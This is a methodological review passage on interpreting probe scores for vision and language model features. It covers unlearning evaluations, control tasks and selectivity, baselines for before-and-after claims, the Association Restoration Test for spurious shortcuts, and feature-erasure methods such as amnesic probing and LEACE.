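| Model | Own accuracy on the removed class | Probe on the removed class | Probe on the other nine |
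|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.2% | 98.1% |
| Retrained without the class | 0% | 45.1% | 98.3% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 46.0% | 98.1% |
| UNSIR | 0% | 54.2% | 23.9% |
| SSD | 0% | 70.2% | 97.4% |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 74.7% | 97.5% |
| POUR-P | 0% | 83.4% | 98.1% |

The probe recovered the class at more than four times the chance rate from a network that had not been trained on it. With chance as the baseline, SSD would seem to have kept most of the original network's information about the class, but relative to the retrained model it kept 25 of 53 points, or about 47%, and SCRUB kept less than 2%. The score for UNSIR is hard to interpret because that method badly damaged the features of the other classes.

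Even the retrained model had learned from other images, because Yong and colleagues started the CIFAR-10 networks from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100. They also appear to have scored each probe on the images used to fit it, which could raise the 45%. They fitted each probe for only ten passes at a low learning rate, which could lower the figure.

If a linear probe scores the same on an unlearned model and a retrained one, it can read the removed class equally well from both, but their features can still differ. Yong and colleagues trained ten retrained models with different random seeds and compared their features on the removed class using CKA. Another retrained model had an average similarity of 0.80 to these ten. The SCRUB model averaged 0.52, well outside the normal variation among retrained models.

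Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, ran a similar comparison on three datasets, using held-out test images. The last column covers five methods (NegGrad+, random labels, SalUn, SCRUB and UNSIR) that brought the models' own accuracy on the removed classes to zero or close to it in most settings:

| Dataset and number of classes removed | Chance | Probe on original | Probe on retrained model | Probe after removal methods |
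|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 | 10% | 94.0% | 77.4% | 67.1–92.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 3 | 10% | 94.0% | 67.3% | 70.6–90.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 1 | 1% | 75.0% | 85.2% | 67.2–79.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 | 1% | 75.9% | 60.9% | 62.3–72.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1 | 0.5% | 60.8% | 46.4% | 55.6–61.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 20 | 0.5% | 66.1% | 30.4% | 54.7–61.1% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that the removal methods mostly disconnect the head from features that remain in the backbone. The results for 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet support this conclusion well, since a probe scored at least 24 points higher after every method than on the retrained model. For one class of CIFAR-100, however, the retrained model scored higher than the original and every model produced by a removal method, so a probe score near 75% on that class is not evidence that a removal method failed.

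It seems odd that a network could represent a class better without training on it. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so chance may explain part of the result. The measure also counts only how many images of the removed class the probe labels correctly, so a probe can score higher by overusing that label. On the other 99 classes, the probe was 1.9 points less accurate than the retrained model's own head, a difference of about 190 test images. If the probe assigned all of those images to the removed class, it would use that label wrongly more often than correctly.

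The baseline was 45% in one CIFAR-10 experiment and 77% in the other, although both removed a single class. The teams used different probe settings, and Gao and colleagues apparently averaged over all ten choices of class, which would explain why the original model's accuracy was exactly the same on the removed and retained classes. A researcher therefore has to retrain and probe a model under the same conditions instead of using another paper's baseline.

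### Control tasks and the capacity of the probe

A probe can also score well by memorising its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this for language models. In their main example, a probe reads the part of speech of each word from its feature vector. For the control task, they gave every distinct word one of the same 45 labels at random and kept that label wherever the word appeared. Grammar is no help with these labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

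| Probe | Part of speech | Random label for each word | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe raised its score by 0.1 points on the real task, part-of-speech tagging, and by 21.6 points on the control task. The larger probe's high tagging score is therefore weaker evidence about the features than the linear probe's nearly identical score, although the linear probe could also memorise a good deal.

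A control can also change which layer looks better. In the language model ELMo, the first layer gave slightly higher accuracy on parts of speech than the second (97.2% to 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 to 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise, which would help with both the part-of-speech task and the control task.

However, selectivity doesn't cleanly separate what the probe learns from what the features provide. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that the features can help a probe fit even random labels, because a backbone that represents the identity of each word makes the control task easier for any probe. The paper's prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on such a control, which would have made it the least selective probe tested, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

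Photographs rarely repeat exactly as words do, so an image probe needs a different kind of control, such as shuffling labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for language models, where a probe could score well just by detecting a feature vector's position in a chain of reasoning. It shuffles the labels among the vectors at each position and fits a new probe. The real probes did better than these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 in AUC. On Waterbirds, one could shuffle the bird labels separately among the images with land backgrounds and those with water backgrounds. A probe fitted to those labels could still use the background but not the bird, so any advantage of the real probe would come from the bird.

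The simplest control shuffles all the labels. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) repeats this ten times and averages the scores, so the baseline depends less on any one shuffle. This control can reveal a leak between training and test images, or a score that comes from always guessing the largest class, but it can't show whether an untrained model would also score well. In *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), another study of a language model, probes with shuffled labels scored 50%, exactly chance. With the real labels, the median score on the untrained model was 65% at one place in the network and 80% at another.

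In that study, median probe accuracy was 99.8% at the first trained checkpoint and 99.9% at the end of training, so it couldn't show how the features changed in between. Comparing probe accuracy before and after fine-tuning has the same weakness when both scores are close to 100%. Testing finer distinctions may help, though in this study accuracy also reached the ceiling on a harder task.

Probe accuracies are not directly comparable between tasks with different numbers of classes. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) rescales accuracy so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1. An accuracy of 60% then becomes 0.5 with five classes and 0.2 with two. This rescaling corrects for guessing, but not for information that a probe can already read from an untrained network.

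### Few images, and shortcuts in the probe's data

The number of training examples affects how much a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang cut the training set from about 40,000 sentences to 4,000 and 400. For parts of speech, this raised selectivity with little loss of accuracy, because a general rule needs fewer examples than a list of memorised words. On a harder grammatical task, the smaller sets reduced accuracy considerably. They cite earlier work in which small training sets also helped to distinguish trained features from random ones. A vision researcher could therefore train probes on image sets of several sizes, before and after fine-tuning. If the scores match with 10,000 images but are lower after fine-tuning with 100, the feature has survived but become harder to find.

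More images don't help if a shortcut works in all of them. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) probed vision-language models on diagrams with five labelled nodes. The probe received the features of one image patch and had to predict the colour of node A. In early trials it was almost perfect on some patches because it predicted whatever colour the patch contained, whether or not the node was A.

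To fix this, Yoshida and colleagues added an equal number of diagrams without a node A and labelled them "absent". This removed the shortcut, because the colour in a patch was no longer enough to predict the label. The original score had correctly measured a different feature, the colour in the patch rather than the colour of node A. Balanced groups solve the same problem on Waterbirds, but a researcher has to think of the shortcut before choosing the images.

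### When a low score is misleading

A low probe score doesn't prove that a feature is gone, because the feature may have a form that a linear probe can't match. In an earlier set of drawn faces, Kutluozen and colleagues probed for hue, which runs in a circle from red through the other colours and back to red. A probe that predicts hue as a number from 0 to 1 fails near the ends of the scale, where almost identical reds have values near 0 and near 1. Predicting the sine and cosine of the hue angle avoids this problem. A low score on the 0-to-1 scale can therefore result from how the researcher encoded hue, even if the backbone represents it well.

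Probes can also score poorly when an image contains several objects. A probe on DINOv3-B/16 recovered the geometry of a single face almost perfectly, but when the image contained two independently drawn faces, it explained less than about 45% of the variance in any property. The backbone may still represent both mouths, for instance, but a linear probe also has to match each mouth to the right face.

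The probe may also be in the wrong place. Before fine-tuning, the best features for unfamiliar images often come from intermediate layers, and even within one layer the exact point matters. Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, probed eight points in every block of a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The usual choice is the output of the block. They compared it with the activations inside the block's feedforward network, taking the best layer for each:

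| Images | Block output | Feedforward activations |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 96.6% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.1% | 85.3% |
| DomainNet sketches | 33.0% | 34.9% |
| CIFAR-10 with motion blur | 67.8% | 71.2% |
| CIFAR-10 with speckle noise | 59.8% | 63.4% |

Linear probes on the feedforward activations were more accurate on images that differed strongly from the pretraining set and less accurate on images similar to it. Accuracy on the speckled images dropped to 58.0% after the feedforward network compressed its activations back to the normal width. A linear probe at that point therefore recovers less information than one applied just before the compression.

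Odonnat and colleagues suggest that the wider activations, which have four times as many numbers, help separate the features. A less interesting explanation, based on the random-feature argument, is that any fourfold increase in width makes more properties readable. Probing an untrained transformer at the same points would help decide between the two explanations.

The highest of many noisy probe scores also tends to be too high, so the researcher should choose the layer using validation images. For a before-and-after claim, reporting the scores at every layer is safer, since the best layer may change during fine-tuning.

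### Four baselines for a before-and-after claim

The main baselines answer different questions, so a study may need several of them:

| Baseline | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network of the same architecture | Readability that comes from the input, the architecture and the number of features | Which part of training added the rest |
| Pretrained backbone | Readability before fine-tuning | Whether pretraining was needed for it |
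| Shuffled labels, overall or within groups | Leaks, unequal classes and, within groups, known shortcuts | Whether the network had to learn anything |
| Network trained without the feature | Readability that other training provides | Whether the model uses the feature |

To claim that a pretrained feature survived fine-tuning, a researcher needs to compare the fine-tuned network's probe score with both the pretrained and untrained scores. If all three are equal, the feature is readable, but there is no evidence that pretraining taught the network anything that fine-tuning could destroy. A trained network can also score lower than an untrained one, as Hermann and Lampinen found for shape. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) trained image classifiers on partly random labels. On Tiny ImageNet with 80% of the labels corrupted, a linear probe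 did better on an untrained AlexNet than on the trained one.

The important comparisons for claiming that a network learned the feature *during fine-tuning* are with the pretrained backbone and with a network trained without the feature. Kirichenko and colleagues made the first comparison on Waterbirds and the second on Dominoes, where they used a network trained only on the top digits.

Repeating the pretraining of a model like CLIP without the feature takes a lot of compute, and it may be impossible when the pretraining images are private. Testing a claim about fine-tuning doesn't require this, because the researcher can start from the same pretrained weights, remove or randomise the feature in the fine-tuning images only, and fine-tune a second copy with the same settings. A probe that scores equally well on both copies gives no evidence that fine-tuning on images with the feature made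 the feature more readable.

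## The Association Restoration Test: whether the model can still use what the probe reads

Suitable baselines can show that a model learned a feature, but not that its predictions depend on it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that probes along many directions can reach the same accuracy, so accuracy doesn't reveal which direction, if any, the model uses. To find out, a researcher has to change the features and see whether the predictions change. Lu and Ji (2026) do this for shortcuts in *Association Restoration Test*. They amplify the trace of the background in a model's features, then check whether the model's own head starts making shortcut errors again.

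### Two heads on the same features

Suppose a backbone turns each Waterbirds image into two numbers. The first is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the second is +1 for water and −1 for land. A probe for the background can read the second number and will always be right. Now attach two different heads to this backbone, with a positive score meaning "waterbird":

| Features of the mallard in the forest | Score with weights (1, 0) | Score with weights (1, 0.6) |
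|---|---|---|
| As computed: (1, −1) | 1 | 0.4 |
| Background removed: (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Background tripled: (1, −3) | 1 | −0.8 |

Both heads classify all four groups correctly, so each has a worst-group accuracy of 100%. The probe scores are also the same, because the features are the same. But the first head gives the background zero weight, so no change to the background can affect its answers. The second head uses the background, although not enough to cause an error on ordinary images. When the background signal is tripled, it misclassifies the mallard as a landbird.

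### How the test works

The test needs a trained model and a set of images with known labels and backgrounds. Lu and Ji use held-out training images for this set and measure the effect on separate test images.

1. Compute the feature vector $h$ of each image, and the average $\mu_c$ for each class $c$. Subtract the class average, so that the difference between waterbirds and landbirds doesn't dominate.
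2. Weaken whatever still lies along the line between the two class averages. If $P$ projects onto that line, the result is

$$\tilde h = (I - \rho P)(h - \mu_c).$$

   Lu and Ji set $\rho = 0.5$, which removes half of this component.
3. Within each class, find the direction from one background to the other. With $a_1$ for land and $a_2$ for water, it is

$$u_c = \frac{d_c}{\lVert d_c \rVert}, \qquad d_c = \mathbb{E}[\tilde h \mid y = c,\, a = a_2] - \mathbb{E}[\tilde h \mid y = c,\, a = a_1].$$

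4. Discard weak directions. Lu and Ji keep $u_c$ only if the two backgrounds lie more than half a standard deviation apart along it and each has at least 20 images. This is a lenient requirement, since two bell curves half a standard deviation apart allow only about 60% accuracy.
5. For each test image, amplify its deviation from the class average along that direction:

$$h' = h + \beta\, u_c u_c^\top (h - \mu_c).$$

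With the usual setting, $\beta = 2$, the deviation becomes three times as large. If the test discarded the direction for a class, that class's features stay unchanged.
6. Apply the model's original head to $h'$ and measure the drop in worst-group accuracy.

If waterbirds appear equally often on both backgrounds, their average in the two-number example is (1, 0) and $u_c$ is (0, 1). The test then turns the mallard's (1, −1) into (1, −3), as in the last row of the table.

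Because the head is linear, its weights determine the effect exactly. With two classes, the score changes by

$$v^\top h' - v^\top h = \beta\,(v^\top u_c)\; u_c^\top (h - \mu_c).$$

The first bracket is the head's weight along the background direction, and the last factor is how far this image is from its class average. Any nonzero weight causes errors if $\beta$ is large enough. In the example, a head with a background weight of 0.6 fails once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.7, but one with a weight of 0.1 fails only above 9. The test therefore measures how strongly a head depends on the background, and $\beta$ sets how much dependence counts as a failure. On CelebA, the average drop rose from 4.2 points at $\beta = 0.25$ to 32.2 at $\beta = 2$.

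### Readable after mitigation

Lu and Ji applied the test to ResNet-50 models pretrained on ImageNet. Besides Waterbirds and CelebA they used SpuCoDogs, where small dogs usually appear indoors and big dogs outdoors. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with several ways of reducing a shortcut:

- Balanced retraining starts again from the ImageNet weights and trains on balanced groups.
- Deep feature reweighting retrains only the head.
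- Group DRO reduces the loss on the worst group.
- JTT trains twice, giving more weight the second time to images that the first model got wrong.
- Four unlearning methods (NegGrad+, SCRUB, SalUn and SSD) normally remove a class. Lu and Ji adapted them to make the background harder to predict within each class, while keeping the bird label.

Linear probes showed almost no change in the features. Within each class, they predicted the background with 85.0% accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning, and 84.6% on average after the seven mitigation methods other than balanced retraining. The corresponding accuracies were 77.6% and 77.4% on CelebA, and 95.1% and 95.2% on SpuCoDogs. The standard deviation across these methods was at most 0.8 points, so even the adapted unlearning methods, which penalised this kind of readability during training, barely reduced it. Deep feature reweighting cannot change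 the features, because it does not alter the backbone.

### Restoring the shortcut

Amplifying the background had very different effects on these models, despite their similar probe scores. The table gives worst-group accuracy before the test and the drop, in percentage points, that the test caused:

| Method | Waterbirds: before | Drop | CelebA: before | Drop | SpuCoDogs: before | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
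| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.8% | 7.3 | 36.7% | 22.8 | 33.4% | 31.4 |
| Balanced retraining | 50.3% | 3.0 | 80.6% | 2.7 | 77.4% | 2.2 |
| Head retraining | 81.3% | 9.2 | 81.7% | 24.5 | 86.0% | 11.4 |
| Group DRO | 64.0% | 8.7 | 82.6% | 23.7 | 85.6% | 10.8 |
| JTT | 30.3% | 7.1 | 78.5% | 26.8 | 83.0% | 11.4 |
| Adapted NegGrad+ | 38.9% | 28.2 | 81.8% | 35.7 | 70.6% | 36.2 |
| Adapted SCRUB | 28.3% | 19.9 | 57.2% | 32.8 | 55.8% | 45.8 |
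| Adapted SalUn | 20.6% | 12.8 | 82.8% | 28.9 | 68.0% | 44.4 |
| Adapted SSD | 36.8% | 20.1 | 81.1% | 47.8 | 64.6% | 21.0 |

On CelebA, balanced retraining and adapted SSD had almost the same worst-group accuracy before the test. Amplifying the trace of gender lowered that accuracy by 2.7 points for balanced retraining and 47.8 points for adapted SSD. The SSD model evidently still depended much more on gender than its accuracy before the test suggested.

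Lu and Ji also measure *shortcut errors*, the share of conflicting images, such as waterbirds on land, that the model labels according to their background. For adapted NegGrad+ on Waterbirds, this share rose from about 50% to 87%.

They treat a drop of more than 15 points as a sign that the shortcut can be restored. If the drop is smaller and the background is readable, they treat this as a sign that the head no longer depends much on the background. In several settings, they consider head retraining and group DRO closer to the second case. On CelebA, however, both methods show drops well above 15 points, as does every other method except balanced retraining.

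The comparison between ordinary fine-tuning and head retraining is clearer, because only the head differs. On CelebA, the test lowered worst-group accuracy by 22.8 points with the ordinary head and 24.5 with the retrained one. The retrained head clearly reduced the drop only on SpuCoDogs, from 31.4 points to 11.4. A head fitted to balanced images can therefore be much more accurate on the worst group and still fail when the spurious feature becomes stronger. In another test, Lu and Ji added date stamps to skin images, mostly to pictures of melanoma, and head retraining had the clearest drop, at 31.8 points.

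A head can learn to resist amplified features if its training includes them. Lu and Ji froze the backbone of the adapted NegGrad+ model and retrained its head on ordinary and amplified features. On SpuCoDogs, the new head's worst-group accuracy was 79.2% on ordinary features and 74.8% on amplified ones, compared with 70.6% and 34.4% for the old head. On CelebA, retraining raised accuracy on amplified features from 46.1% to 71.1% but lowered it on ordinary features from 81.8% to 50.6%. Because the backbone was frozen, these changes are entirely due to how the head used it.

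### Weak models and inconsistent figures

The Waterbirds models are unusually poor. Ordinary fine-tuning reached a worst-group accuracy of 11.8%, compared with 60% to 75% in most of the earlier experiments. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) reports an average of 75.8% for a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. None of the methods that Lu and Ji compared matched even the 88.7% that Kirichenko and colleagues got from an ImageNet backbone without fine-tuning and a head trained on balanced data.

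The held-out images may explain part of this. The test needs at least 20 waterbirds on land, and the training set contains only 56, so holding out the test images would leave at most 36 for training. A model at 11.8% can't lose more than 11.8 points, so it can't reach the 15-point guide, and its small drop of 7.3 points doesn't mean that it is robust. Its shortcut errors rose by 35.9 points, which better indicates how much it depends on the background.

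Some of the reported figures also contradict each other. With only two classes, every error on a conflicting image is a shortcut error, so the shortcut error rate is an average over the conflicting groups, and the worst group's error rate is at least as high. For head retraining on Waterbirds, the reported drop of 9.2 points implies a worst-group accuracy of 72.1% after the test. But the reported shortcut error rate rises from 17.2% to 55.4%, which implies a worst-group accuracy of at most 44.6%, a drop of at least 36.7 points. Unless the two measures come from different images, at least one of these figures is wrong. If the 9.2-point drop is wrong, head retraining on Waterbirds is highly restorable, not mildly so as that drop suggests.

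The figures for JTT on SpuCoDogs conflict even before the test, with a worst-group accuracy of 83.0% and a shortcut error rate of 31.7%. Two other combinations are inconsistent by about 3 points after the test.

On CelebA, the problem is instead that Lu and Ji count non-blond women as conflicting, although they outnumber blond women in the training set by 7,162 to 2,300. The other conflicting group, blond men, has only 138 members. An increase in "shortcut errors" therefore mostly means that the model calls more non-blond women blond, while the usual concern is that it misses blond men.

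### Is the amplified direction really the background?

As a control, Lu and Ji repeated the procedure with random directions. The average drop across the mitigation methods was at most 0.1 points on any dataset, compared with 16.5 on Waterbirds, 32.2 on CelebA and 28.3 on SpuCoDogs for the estimated directions. When they shuffled the background labels before estimating the direction, the drops were 0.3 to 1.2 points.

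This makes accidental damage unlikely, but random directions are too weak a control here. In a space of 2,048 features, a random direction contains on average about 0.05% of the variance, so tripling an image's deviation along it hardly moves the feature vector. Tripling the deviation along the background direction can move it a long way. A stricter control would push the features equally far along random directions. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) does this with 100 random directions of matched length. In one vision-language model, the direction with by far the strongest effect identified the task with only 54% accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5%, so probe accuracy would have been a bad guide to which direction mattered.

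A more demanding comparison, amplifying the label direction instead of the background, lowered worst-group accuracy by 18.0, 24.0 and 28.0 points on the three datasets, about as much as the real test did. But it changed shortcut errors by at most 2.5 points, while the real test raised them by 35.5, 17.6 and 25.2 points. A drop in worst-group accuracy alone is therefore not evidence of a restored shortcut.

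The estimated background direction overlaps with the label direction, and the size of the result depends heavily on that overlap. When Lu and Ji removed the overlap completely, by setting $\rho = 1$, the average drop on CelebA fell to 1.9 points. One explanation is that the usual test mostly pushes images towards the wrong hair colour. Another is that a trained head's weights tend to lie along the line between the class averages, so moving images perpendicular to that line will hardly affect the score even if the model uses gender. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

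The test also uses each image's true label to choose the class average and the direction. This is reasonable in a diagnostic test, but it makes the size of the push depend on information the model doesn't have. When the predicted label was used, the average drops were 13.2, 25.5 and 18.5 points, so most of the effect remained. Shortcut errors rose by 23.0, 12.0 and 14.5 points, about 60% to 70% as much as with the true label.

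The test's result also depends on the mix of images used to compute the class average. If 95% of the waterbirds are on water, their average background value is 0.9, rather than the 0 of a balanced mix. The mallard in the forest then deviates by −1.9, and the test moves its background value from −1 to −4.8. A waterbird on water moves only from 1 to 1.2. A head with a background weight of 0.25 would classify the mallard correctly with the balanced average, but not with the skewed one. Drops are therefore comparable between models only if the class averages were computed from the same mix of groups.

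### Removing a feature instead of amplifying it

An older approach removes the feature the probe reads and measures how the predictions change. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) developed it in *Amnesic Probing* for BERT, a language model that predicts missing words. They fit a linear probe for a property, project the feature vectors onto the space perpendicular to the probe's directions, and repeat until no new probe does better than always guessing the most common class. They then pass the altered vectors to the model's original output layer. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions.

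| Property | Probe accuracy | Largest class | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, fine categories | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, broad categories | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

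BERT's word prediction accuracy was about 94% before any removal. A probe could easily read where phrases begin, but removing that information didn't reduce the model's accuracy. Removing part-of-speech information greatly reduced accuracy, but it also removed 585 of BERT's 768 directions, and losing that many would have caused much of the damage whatever they encoded. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the effect of removal.

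The repeated projections can change the features more than necessary. *LEACE* (2023) replaces them with a single formula that prevents every linear classifier from reading the property while changing the features as little as possible. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeats the BERT experiments with such methods because they should remove the target property more precisely.

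According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), removing information tests whether a model's behaviour depends on it, while copying features from one input into another tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour. Lu and Ji's amplification test is closer to the second kind, since it checks whether more background signal is enough to bring the shortcut back.

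Removing the background direction also removes part of the bird direction when the two overlap. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that if their cosine is $r$, only $1 - r^2$ of the bird direction's squared length remains, so $r = 0.6$ means a loss of 36%. A drop in accuracy after removal could therefore come from damage to the core feature. On CelebA, where overlap makes the restoration test hard to interpret, it would make removal hard to interpret too. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) tries to avoid this problem by estimating the directions of both concepts together. Its worst-group accuracy fell only from 81.5% to 80.3% between the weakest and strongest correlations tested.

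### Erasure and replacement in vision models

Vision models may also not use features that a probe can read. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) fine-tuned vision transformers to count objects. In the final layer, linear probes could read the count accurately from the features at the objects' positions, but replacing those features had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, probes did poorly, yet replacing the features strongly affected the answer. A low probe score therefore can't rule out that the model uses the features, at least when further layers process them.

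*Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) ranked the features of a pretrained ResNet-50 by how much they depended on the background. New linear classifiers that used only the 50 least dependent features had clearly higher worst-group accuracy than classifiers that used all of them. Because these classifiers were new, the result shows that background features can lower a head's worst-group accuracy, but not how much an existing head used them. Individual features also seemed to mix object and background information, which makes it difficult to delete one without the other.

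*Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) edits a trained model directly and reports improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Strengthening the correction past a certain point lowered worst-group accuracy again because a different group became the worst. Researchers who weaken a feature to test whether the model uses it therefore need to check every group, since worst-group accuracy can stay the same even when the worst group changes.

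A removed feature can also come back if the edit happens too early in the network. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE on a transformer for astronomical images to erase information about how spread out an object was. After one more attention step, in which each position combines information from the others, a probe could read the property almost as well as without the erasure. The later layers could evidently reconstruct it from what remained.

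Wang and Lu found a related effect on Waterbirds. They ran a model on two images of the same bird with different backgrounds, then replaced the features at the background's positions in one with those from the other. In early layers, this reproduced most of the change in the prediction. From about 60% of the way through the network, it usually had little effect, because information about the background had spread to other positions. This happened in 91% of image pairs with a ResNet-50 and 93% with a vision transformer. Removing background information only from its original positions in a late layer would therefore leave much of its influence intact. Lu and Ji avoid this problem by editing the final feature vector, which goes straight to the head.

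### Features that no image produces

All these edits can create feature vectors that no real image would produce. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) gives a visible example with raw pixels. Its method stopped a linear classifier from detecting glasses in photographs of faces by putting something like sunglasses on everyone, so the altered pictures didn't look like ordinary faces without glasses.

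Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that common editing methods often move features away from their natural range. This shift is harmless if later layers ignore it. But the edited features may activate parts of the network that real inputs never activate, so the edit can produce the expected answer through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use.

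Checking that the edited vector lies close to real ones isn't enough. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models that stayed inactive on all ordinary test prompts, so they could tell which edits produced the expected answer only through those pathways. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", distance from the nearest natural features was worse than chance at identifying such edits. In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, edits almost never relied on unusual activity in individual units, so the problem may be rare in some networks.

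Hidden pathways are less of a problem for the restoration test because it edits the input to a linear head. The head applies the same weights to ordinary and amplified features, so if amplification changes the score, the head already had some weight along that direction. The amplified features can still be unrealistic, though. A ResNet-50's final features are averages of ReLU outputs and can't be negative, but the test can make them negative. There may also be no photograph of a forest three times as "forest-like" as the average one. A large drop at $\beta = 2$ is therefore better evidence that the head depends on the background than that the model would make the same errors on real images.

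To make the result more realistic, researchers can find the smallest $\beta$ that changes each prediction, then check whether real images of the same class ever deviate that far along $u_c$. On Waterbirds, they can also paste the same bird onto a different background and compare the model's two predictions, without editing the features.
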